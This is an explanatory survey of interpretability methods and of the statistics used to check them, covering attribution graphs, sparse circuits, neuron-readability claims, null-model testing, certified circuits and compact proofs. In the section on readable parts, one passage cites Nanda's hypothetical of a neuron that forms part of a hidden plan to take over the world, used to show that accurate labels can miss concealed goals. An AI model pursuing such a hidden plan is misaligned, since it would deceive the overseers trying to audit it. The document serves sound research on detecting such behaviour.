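Even a good dictionary only lists features, without showing how they affect one another. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing these effects in *Circuit Tracing*, by Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues, along with a companion paper of case studies, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The method uses transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. In Anthropic's version, a feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

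Putting these features in place of the MLP layers gives a replacement model. It is a rough copy. For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore correct it:

1. They run the original model and save its attention patterns and rescaling factors, then hold both fixed in the replacement.
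2. At every layer and token they calculate an error term, e = y − ŷ, where y is the original MLP output and ŷ is what the features predict.
3. They add the error terms back, which makes the corrected replacement match the original exactly on that prompt.
4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to every later feature and to the output. With the attention patterns fixed, these contributions simply add up.
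5. They remove the weakest connections and group similar features by hand.

The result is an attribution graph, a diagram that runs from the input tokens through features to the output. The error terms guarantee the exact match in the third step, so the match is not evidence for the graph. The error terms are also unexplained, so any path that leads back to one stops there. The graph doesn't explain why an attention head drew on one token and ignored another, because the method copies the attention patterns from the original model.

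In the rhyming example, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and the graph connected them to the words leading up to the rhyme. This suggests that the model planned possible rhymes in advance instead of looking for one only at the end of the line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they also inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green".

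These last experiments are the important ones because they changed the original model, whereas a replacement model could produce the right word by a method the original never uses. In an interview for O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, Ameisen said more generally that models "a lot of the time" decide what to say several tokens ahead. The rhyme result is good evidence that one model does this on this kind of prompt, but it is no evidence of how often it happens elsewhere.

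Anthropic estimates that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Both judgements come from the people who built the method and chose the prompts.

Other researchers can now check such results, because Michael Hanna, Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues released open tools in 2025 that draw attribution graphs for small public models. Later that year, Jatin Nainani and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model than Haiku, on the same rhyming task and found that it improvised. On programming problems, whether it planned varied, even from one token to the next. These results are consistent with the Haiku finding, but they show that it is specific to a model and task, and that a test for planning can come out negative.

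### Training a model to have small circuits

Another response to tangled networks is to train a less tangled one. Leo Gao, Achyuta Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They forced nearly all of a model's weights to be zero during training, so each neuron has only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Unlike an SAE, which produces a sparse description of an existing model's activations, this method changes the model itself.

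The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it with everything else mean-ablated. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar training loss.

In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same mark that opened it, single or double. One neuron becomes active on any quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. A programmer might well write the algorithm the same way, and each step corresponds to an identifiable part of the model.

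The sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the model worse. Larger sparse models do better on both counts, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than current language models have.

A readable circuit in a sparse model also does not explain an ordinary model that behaves the same way, because the two may use different algorithms, as the clock and pizza models did for addition. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training maps that translate activations between a sparse model and an existing ordinary one. Their results were preliminary, and it is again unclear how much of an explanation comes from the translation.

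### The claim that neurons were readable all along

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped write *Zoom In*, now thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for what they saw. He attributes InceptionV1's messy last layer to its architecture and to weak tools. He reports that in a model of the same size, trained on the same data but with newer architectural features, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

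His alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the mixture arbitrary. Another neuron seemed to respond to "pr", to strings of encoded web addresses and to some Bengali. According to the passage quoted in the newsletter thezvi, he decoded the addresses and found that they contained "pr" words.

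Neurons in language models like Qwen3-32B can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign of a neuron's activation is called a pole. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Hindustan Times reports that he also judged about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL to have one main meaning. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started judged only 1.7 per cent of that model's 307,200 neurons interpretable.

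The 2023 project used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of each neuron, then tested how well a simulation based on that explanation predicted the neuron's activations. Unlike the new figures, the resulting scores measure the quality of the explanation, so a neuron could score poorly because GPT-4 had explained it badly.

| Source | Model | What was counted | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
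| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons | "Most generous measure" of interpretability | 1.7% |
| Hindustan Times, on Cammarata | GPT-2 XL | 500 sampled neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

The two GPT-2 XL figures at least concern the same model. With 500 neurons, the sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain the gap, but better tools or a more lenient criterion could. The Qwen figure also comes from a different model and counts poles rather than neurons. Counting poles raises the figure, because a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two clean poles. If the two ends of a neuron were independent, 90 per cent of poles being clean would mean that only 81 per cent of neurons had one main job at each end.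 thezvi, which is broadly favourable to the essay, also says that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable.

Cammarata concedes much of this. He writes in a footnote that the figure depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what one views as "one thing", and that he included it because early readers wanted a number. His "Titanic" neuron, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which he counts as related to its main function. The system in *NeuronScope* (2026) would probably produce a different count, because it splits a neuron's responses into clusters and explains each cluster separately.

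Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought that the essay's definition of a single meaning was too loose and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Findings by Gong, Lai and colleagues in *Signal in the Noise* support a position between these two views. They found that polysemantic structure carries over from one language model to another, so it isn't random, but they describe the associations behind it as not fully intelligible.

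### What the technical paper tested

The technical paper promised in the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so its results do not directly check the 90 per cent figure, but they do replace some of the judgement with measurements.

Tigges and colleagues first set the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations to zero on each run, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. They then traced which earlier parts drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, and grouped the neuron's activations that play the same role into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that mattered far more than the rest. They also describe some neurons as "genuinely polysemantic".

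Finally, they had AI agents write a description of each neuron and used the descriptions to make predictions. A judge model that read a description could tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Even a vague description could do well on this test. If a neuron fired on passages about the Titanic, "sea travel" would separate most of them from random text. A harder test would use similar passages, such as ones about other ships. Simulating the neuron token by token is also more demanding. When the researchers removed a neuron and put simulated values in place of its strong activations, they repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.

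All this assumes that strong activations are the ones that matter. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. But Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, had found that the very highest activations account for only a small part of a neuron's causal effect, and that weaker ones often come from quite different inputs. The findings may differ partly because the studies define "high" differently. The top 3 per cent of a million tokens is 30,000 tokens, while someone inspecting a neuron by eye might read 20 examples. *Curve Detectors*, an earlier study of InceptionV1, looked beyond the strongest activations by sorting images at many levels of activation. Weak responses came from edges and angles, which are similar to curves, so a second function would have to be rare.

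A separate group studied what neurons output and found more reason to look at them again. An MLP neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This claim is narrower than saying that a neuron has one meaning, but for tracing a computation, what a neuron contributes may matter more than the full range of inputs that activate it.

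Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, likewise found that neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features. They traced circuits directly through the neurons, which avoids the replacement model, its error terms and its dependence on a random seed.

### Readable parts and a complete explanation

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every label were accurate. He told the Hindustan Times's source, in effect, that understanding some of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture. His example is a neuron for pointed objects that, together with a representation of socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. The label "pointed objects" would be accurate, but nobody would learn of the plan from it.

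The number of neurons involved makes this a practical worry as well as a philosophical one. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) took the 2.9 per cent rise in loss as a limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within it. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons. A bigger model may therefore have narrower neurons but more of them for a reader to combine.

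Some behaviours depend on small combinations of neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looked for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that work together. Groups of at most 128 neurons within one layer passed tests of necessity and sufficiency on 10.3 per cent of new prompts, including some that involved grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. The remaining prompts may need larger groups, or groups that span several layers. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) found general patterns, such as a tipping point, by silencing 40,000 to 53,000 neurons at a time. Very few of those neurons served only one pattern or topic.

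### A label fitted after the fact

The cat-and-car neuron shows how hard it is to judge a label. Cammarata says he looked again at images he had seen hundreds of times and realised almost at once that the neuron detects V shapes. A cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle both taper to a point. Other pointed things, such as a pool table's corner or a bullet train's nose, also excite the neuron, and round shapes inhibit it. He revised the essay on 30 October, and Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the new version still describes the neuron as detecting cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

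The pool table supports the label, since nobody would have expected it from "cats and cars". But Cammarata found the label by looking for something the images share, and any two objects share something. The revision also weakens the claim, because if the neuron responds to V shapes and also to cats and cars as such, it may have several meanings with a single origin.

The two readings make different predictions for images in which shape and object come apart:

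| New image | If the neuron detects V shapes | If it detects cats and cars |
|---|---|---|
| V-shaped object that is neither cat nor car | Fires | Silent |
| Cat or car with no V shape in view | Silent | Fires |
| Cat or car with a clear V shape | Fires | Fires |
| Round object that is neither | Silent | Silent |

A blind test would start by fixing both labels in writing. Someone who had not seen the neuron's activations would then choose the new images, and other people would use each label to predict how strongly the neuron responds to each image. Nobody would run the network until these predictions were made. If the first two kinds of image both produced strong responses, neither label would be adequate, and the revised account would look closer to the truth.

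Examining one neuron cannot show how many neurons have a single meaning, so the test would have to cover a random sample and include fakes. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, describes a small test of this kind. AI labellers received passages that had strongly activated particular neurons, without knowing which model the neurons came from. The test also included 96 fake neurons, made by combining passages from different neurons, and the labellers found a function in none of them. Those fakes were easy to spot because their passages had no common source. A better fake would combine passages from just two unrelated neurons, so that it resembled a truly polysemantic neuron. If labellers found one main function for 90 per cent of real neurons but also for half of these fakes, the 90 per cent figure would mostly reflect their ingenuity in finding a common theme.

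## Chance results, false findings and measurement error

Any method of studying networks can lead researchers to report something that isn't there, as when a labeller finds one main function in a fake neuron. Researchers can measure how often this happens by running the method on a system that has nothing to find.

In the best-known example, from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to predict what the photographs showed, because they had tested many places at once without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues' *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has the same problem, and others that are harder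 to fix.

### Testing a thousand parts

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 parts of a network. The researcher counts a part as important if an unimportant part would show an effect at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. If none of the parts is important, about 50 (1,000 × 0.05) will still pass the test.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5 per cent, but weak real effects may no longer pass. Without the correction, testing all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small at the 5 per cent level would give about seven false positives, and testing the 32,491 connections in Mahale's study would give about 1,600.

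*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the dead salmon result in BERT, an early language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and looked for directions in its activations that correlated with whether a review was favourable. Several correlations were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, though they would probably not remain so after a correction for multiple comparisons.

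A probe trained on the same random network also predicted the sentiment better than chance. A correction doesn't help here, because the network does contain the information. A random network gives the word "terrible" the same starting numbers every time, so the average over a sentence depends on which words it contains, and the probe can learn which words go with bad reviews. Its accuracy is therefore no evidence that training taught the network anything about sentiment.

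### Comparing with a random network

The remedy is to compare the result with a null model, a system that is known to lack the claimed structure, instead of with random guessing. The researcher applies the same method to B random networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

If none of 100 random networks matches a result, its p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. If four match it, the p-value is 5/101, just under 0.05.

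Twenty random networks are enough to get a p-value below 0.05 in a single test, but a researcher would need 19,999 to reach the corrected threshold of 0.00005 for 1,000 parts. It takes less compute to compare the best of the 1,000 parts in the trained network with the best of the 1,000 in each random network, which directly accounts for having searched 1,000 parts.

Several familiar results look weaker when trained networks are compared with random ones. Sentiment probes beat random guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 random versions. The gap between the trained and random versions did grow in later layers, so the test's result is only weak evidence that those layers add nothing. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, beat probes on the random versions only in the middle layers.

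In a third experiment, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations on their names. The probe explained about 45 per cent of the variation using the trained embeddings alone, and about 38 per cent after those embeddings had passed through layers with random weights. It did clearly better using the trained model's last layers, so the layers had learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

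The last experiment kept the trained embeddings, while the sentiment experiment randomised everything. Comparison with the first null model shows what the later layers contribute, while comparison with the second shows what the whole of training contributes. Researchers can also shuffle the labels, rotate the activations or use a partly trained network, and they need to report which null model they chose.

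Beating a random network is still a low bar, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges. The paper therefore proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher first specifies the questions that the explanation should answer, such as "what would the network output if this activation were different?" The explanation's error is its average mistake over those questions,

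L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, explanation's answer to q),

where e is the explanation, q is a question drawn at random and D measures how far apart two answers are. Interchange intervention accuracy is a special case. The questions are random swaps, D is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and the accuracy is 1 − L. Since researchers try only some of the possible swaps, the accuracy needs a margin of error. A score of 90 per cent on 200 randomly chosen swaps is uncertain by about four percentage points either way.

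More swaps would shrink that margin, but they would not help if even the best explanation fits badly, if several explanations fit equally well, or if the score measures something other than what the claim describes.

The paper argues that many of the better methods for avoiding these failures, such as random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers have introduced one case at a time. This is its answer to the objection that each failure calls for a better method rather than for statistics. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. That seems right, as long as nobody later cites the exploration as a test.

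### Readable features in random transformers

Researchers often use scores for sparse autoencoders to judge whether the features are real, which makes these scores a good case for such a comparison. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used autoencoders to compare trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with three kinds of random network. One had the model's weights from before training. The other two had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, and one of these also had new embeddings.

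They also ran a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared. Nothing in this control can consistently represent a word, so a sensible metric should produce a poor score.

The main score tests whether a written explanation predicts what activates a feature. A language model reads passages that activate the feature and writes the explanation. It then reads passages with certain tokens marked and uses the explanation to judge whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature. In the largest model, scores for trained and random networks overlapped, and only the control scored close to chance. Measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations were also often similar. In the smallest models, random networks scored lower than trained ones, so the score's failure to distinguish them depends on the model.

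The random networks' features mostly respond to single tokens. One feature was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something, when "the token Stark" would have been enough.

A different measure did separate the networks. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely its activation spreads over different tokens,

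H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the activation that falls on token t. This quantity, the entropy, is 0 if all the activation is on one token and 2 if it is spread evenly over four. In trained models it rose from layer to layer, whereas in random ones it stayed lower. Entropy is not enough by itself, since the meaningless control had the highest values. But some features of the trained models combined high entropy with a good explanation score. In random networks, the more tokens a feature covered, the worse its explanation tended to do.

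The result shows that a high average score can come from features that a network has without training. It doesn't show that autoencoders find nothing in trained models, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that it does. They tested one family of models and scored 100 features per autoencoder, but a single clear case is enough to make the comparison with an untrained network necessary.

### Circuits as hypotheses

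Researchers can put circuits to a similar test. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals for a circuit into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half the inputs. The test allowed the share to lie between 40 and 60 per cent.
- Independence: with the circuit removed, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
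- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing a useless one. To get useless connections for comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed pieces of those.

Because minimality involves one test per connection, they applied a Bonferroni correction. They tried all three on six circuits. Two came from transformers that a program called Tracr had compiled from known algorithms, so the right circuit was known. The other four came from trained models: the induction circuit, the indirect-object circuit, one that completes variable names in the documentation of Python code, and one that picks a later year in sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19".

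| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2 small, while the others come from toy models. But failing a test only means that a circuit falls short of an ideal, and Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones. The indirect-object and later-year circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. They were clearly not chance findings, although about half of the later-year circuit's connections and about a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's could be removed without loss.

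Passing any of the three tests is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a circuit passes if the data show no clear violation, and a real violation can go undetected in a small sample. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real violation. The equivalence test also does not account for the size of the differences between the circuit's scores and the model's, so a circuit that scored slightly above the model on half the inputs and far below it on the other half would pass.

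Shi and colleagues compared the effects of removing circuits. In the indirect-object and later-year tasks, replacing the values on every connection in the model with those from a corrupted prompt did less damage than replacing only the values on the circuit's connections. This did not happen under zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to evaluate it.

### Whether other examples would give the same circuit

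The circuit a researcher finds also depends on which prompts they happened to use. In 2025 Maxime Méloux, François Portet and Maxime Peyrard studied this variation in EAP-IG, which estimates the importance of every connection from gradients instead of patching each one. According to *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), they found that the circuits changed markedly even when the new prompts were paraphrases of the old ones. Mahale found that the random choice of prompts hardly changed a short statement about which layers dominate. The two results are compatible because many different sets of connections can lie in the same layers.

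Anani and colleagues try to keep only the parts that do not depend on a few examples. Their procedure works with any method of finding circuits:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability, such as 60 per cent.
2. Find a circuit using the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each part is included.
4. Keep a part if it appears in more than, say, 95 per cent of the circuits, allowing for sampling error. Reject it if it is absent equally often, and otherwise make no decision. Undecided parts stay out of the final circuit.

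The guarantee follows from simple arithmetic. If someone changes one example, 60 per cent of the random subsets leave it out and give the same circuit as before. The change can therefore affect at most 40 per cent of the votes, and a part with more than 95 per cent keeps more than 55 per cent, still a majority. For r changes, the chance that a subset leaves out all of them is pʳ, where p is the deletion probability. With a threshold of τ, the majority is safe as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5. The largest such r is

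r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the default for images, r is 1. The guarantee covers a change to a single example.

This arithmetic does not show that the circuit stays the same, which is how Anani and colleagues describe the guarantee. Suppose a method includes a part unless one misleading example is present. On a clean dataset, the part gets every vote. If the misleading example is swapped in, the part gets votes only from the 60 per cent of subsets that leave the example out. It keeps its majority but falls below 95 per cent, so the procedure would now leave it undecided and drop it from the circuit.

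They report guarantees for up to 59 changes on larger datasets. By the same formula, a guarantee for 59 changes requires deleting at least 98.8 per cent of the examples before finding each circuit.

Stability doesn't show whether a circuit is right. A method that always chose the ten lowest-numbered attention heads, whatever the data, would be certified as perfectly stable. Anani and colleagues therefore also measured performance. On GPT-2 small's indirect-object task, their circuit matched the accuracy of the ordinary one with 58 per cent fewer connections. When they repeated the search on other image collections, the certified circuits usually overlapped more than the ordinary ones.

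Their most striking figure needs more caution. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the full image network was right 7 per cent of the time and the certified circuits 94 per cent. But they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100 per cent. A circuit that succeeds where the network nearly always fails also can't be a faithful account of what the network does with those photographs.

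### How precise a score is

Certified Circuits concerns which parts a method selects. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) takes the explanation as given and asks how far its score could be from the one unlimited testing would give.

The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers and chooses a score between 0 and 1. If the number of trials n is fixed in advance, then with 95 per cent confidence the true average lies within

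√(ln 40 / 2n)

of the measured one. For 5,000 trials this is 1.9 percentage points. The formula assumes independent random trials but nothing about how the scores are distributed.

An ordinary margin of error is unreliable if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good, because each check is another chance for a lucky run. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are ranges calculated after every trial so that, with 95 per cent confidence, all of them contain the true value. The simplest version widens the margin at 5,000 trials from 1.9 to 4.6 points.

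A more efficient version imagines a gambler who bets against a proposed average. If the average is correct, the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever turning 1 dollar into 20, so reaching 20 dollars rules it out. Wrong averages are ruled out quickly when the scores vary little. In Asiaee's experiments, this method reduced the number of trials needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

Researchers may also want to concentrate on cases that look likely to fail. Asiaee allows this as long as each result is weighted to correct for the uneven sampling. If a kind of intervention makes up 10 per cent of the claim's range but 12 per cent of the trials, each of its results gets a weight of 10/12.

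One experiment shows what the guarantee leaves open. Asiaee compressed a layer of a network that reads handwritten digits from 512 units to 256 and tested whether the compressed network responded to swaps as the original did. When each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, one compressed version agreed with the original 98 per cent of the time. With a 50 per cent chance, the same version agreed only 56 per cent of the time. Both figures can have narrow and valid margins of error because they measure agreement at different swap rates. A paper that reported only the first figure would be accurate, but readers might expect similar agreement when more units are swapped.

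The experiment on indirect objects has a similar limit. Restoring the clean activations of three name mover heads recovered 96 per cent of GPT-2 small's performance, and restoring 13 heads recovered 97 per cent. Only 110 trials were needed to certify that restoring the three heads recovers at least 90 per cent. But the name movers copy the answer to the output, so restoring them should restore the answer however the model found it. The score also counts any recovery above 100 per cent as 100. If a patch recovers 150 per cent on one prompt and 50 per cent on another, the reported average is 75 per cent rather than 100.

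Asiaee states that the method certifies an estimate but cannot show that the chosen score captures the right mechanism. The method also doesn't correct automatically for trying many circuits and reporting the best one, so the researcher has to add something like a Bonferroni correction.

### Networks with known answers

None of these tests can measure how often a method finds the right circuit, because nobody knows the right circuit in a trained language model. Compiled transformers avoid this problem because their circuits are known. In Shi and colleagues' study, one program reversed a sequence and the other calculated what share of a sequence's symbols were the letter x. Both circuits passed all three tests, which is reassuring because a test that rejected circuits known to be correct would be useless.

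A method that works on compiled networks may fail on trained ones. A compiler can keep each variable in its own place and leave out everything the program doesn't need. Training doesn't guarantee either property, and trained models are difficult to interpret because of backup heads and overlapping features.

Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues introduced InterpBench in 2024. Its small transformers learn their weights by gradient descent, so the weights look more natural than compiled ones. The training also rewards the models for responding to interchange interventions as a chosen algorithm would, and it penalizes any effect that parts outside the intended circuit have on the output. This penalty makes the circuit unusually clean, so success on InterpBench is better read as a minimum requirement than as a prediction of success elsewhere.

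The MIB benchmark, by Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and colleagues (2025), is closer to practice, with four tasks and five models, most of them ordinary language models. The best methods for finding circuits were those that estimate importance from gradients or learn which connections to keep. Distributed alignment search was best at finding a variable of a proposed algorithm, while the features of sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons.

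That ranking is useful, but it partly reflects the information each method is given. Distributed alignment search trains on the same kind of swap that the benchmark scores, whereas an autoencoder learns its features without information about the task. Compiled models were meant to remove uncertainty about which circuit is correct, but the ordinary models have no known correct circuit, so MIB has to score circuits by how well they preserve behaviour.

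### Checking published results

Readers often can't detect these errors in a finished paper, because they can't tell how many parts of the model the researchers tested, or whether the trials stopped when the results happened to be favourable, unless the paper reports it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state the behaviour and inputs they want to explain, the kinds of explanation they considered, the remaining error, the null model and the alternatives they could not exclude. It cites psychology, where researchers responded to a wave of failed replications by registering their plans in advance and using larger samples.

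Others want outsiders to be able to check the work. A call to make mechanistic interpretability auditable appeared at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and *The Story Is Not the Science* proposes to judge papers by re-running their code as well as reading their text. Re-running code can expose missing files, undisclosed settings and numbers that don't match, but not a mistake that the code makes every time. For example, anyone who re-ran Sheng and Fu's program without changing its rule for ties would have got the same misleading overlap.

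## Explanations that can be proved

A proof covers every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody thought to test. When the range is small, as in modular addition, the simplest proof is to run the network on every input, but this requires no understanding of how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) reasoned that people who understand a network should be able to prove a minimum accuracy for it with less work. An explanation can then be judged by how much work it saves and how close the proved accuracy comes to the true accuracy.

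### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one attention head, no MLP layer and about 8,300 weights. The average transformer gets 99.92 per cent of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs right.

The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is 1 smaller. If the input is 50, 49, 20 and 3, about 77 per cent of the attention goes to 50 and nearly all the rest to 49, so 50 should get the highest score. The copying is unreliable for the smallest numbers, up to about 6, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01 per cent of inputs.

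To turn this into a proof, the researchers write a program that reads the network's weights and returns a lower bound on its accuracy. They also prove that the bound never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A wrong explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. This is an advantage over scrubbing and interchange interventions, which a false explanation can pass with a perfect score. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

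One of their proofs uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. For the input (50, 20, 3, 41), it is enough to check simpler inputs that have the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other number, such as (50, 20, 20, 41) and (50, 3, 3, 41). If the network is right on all of them, it must also be right on the original, because a mixture of 20 and 3 can't make the output worse than the more harmful of the two would alone. This leaves on the order of 64³ combinations to check instead of 64⁴.

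Shorter proofs also use the explanation of the attention pattern. Since numbers well below the largest get little attention, the program doesn't check them individually and instead assumes that the most harmful of them is always present.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check up to three different numbers together | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
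| Check at most two numbers together | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third takes 16 times fewer operations than the second, but its guarantee is another 25 points lower. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies in all, and some of the short proofs guaranteed less than 0.001 per cent.

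A proof has been called a "pessimal ablation" because it gives the unexplained parts of a network the values that would do the most damage. The bound it proves is therefore loose when the explanation omits something important. Among proofs of the same length, bounds tended to be tighter for networks that more closely fitted the explanation of attention. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends the method for grading explanations from any source because it rewards accuracy and simplicity together.

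The program still proves only a statement about behaviour. A short, tight proof is good evidence that the structure it exploits is present in the weights, but it does not rule out a different explanation that would support an equally good proof.

### Why small errors add up

Worst-case reasoning gives a weaker guarantee than necessary when it combines cases that can't occur together. Suppose one part of a network contributes y to the score of the right answer and another contributes −y, where y is a number from 0 to 63. The total is always zero. A program that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0 for the first and −63 for the second, as if y were 0 and 63 at once. Moving everything that depends on y into the same part before looking for the worst case avoids this problem. This change alone raised the third proof's guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent.

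This approach works only where the researchers know which quantities vary together. The rest of a network's weights often look like noise, and small errors from noise can add up to a large one in the worst case. For example, suppose the right answer leads by 1 and a thousand errors of size 0.01 affect the scores. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.3 and the right answer still wins, but if they all count against the right answer, they add up to 10 and it loses.

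Gross and colleagues had this problem when they approximated the matrices behind the attention scores one at a time. The approximations were good, but the worst-case bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was useless. They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up. If so, a better explanation would not help, and the problem should get worse in deeper networks, where the worst-case error from one layer carries into the next.

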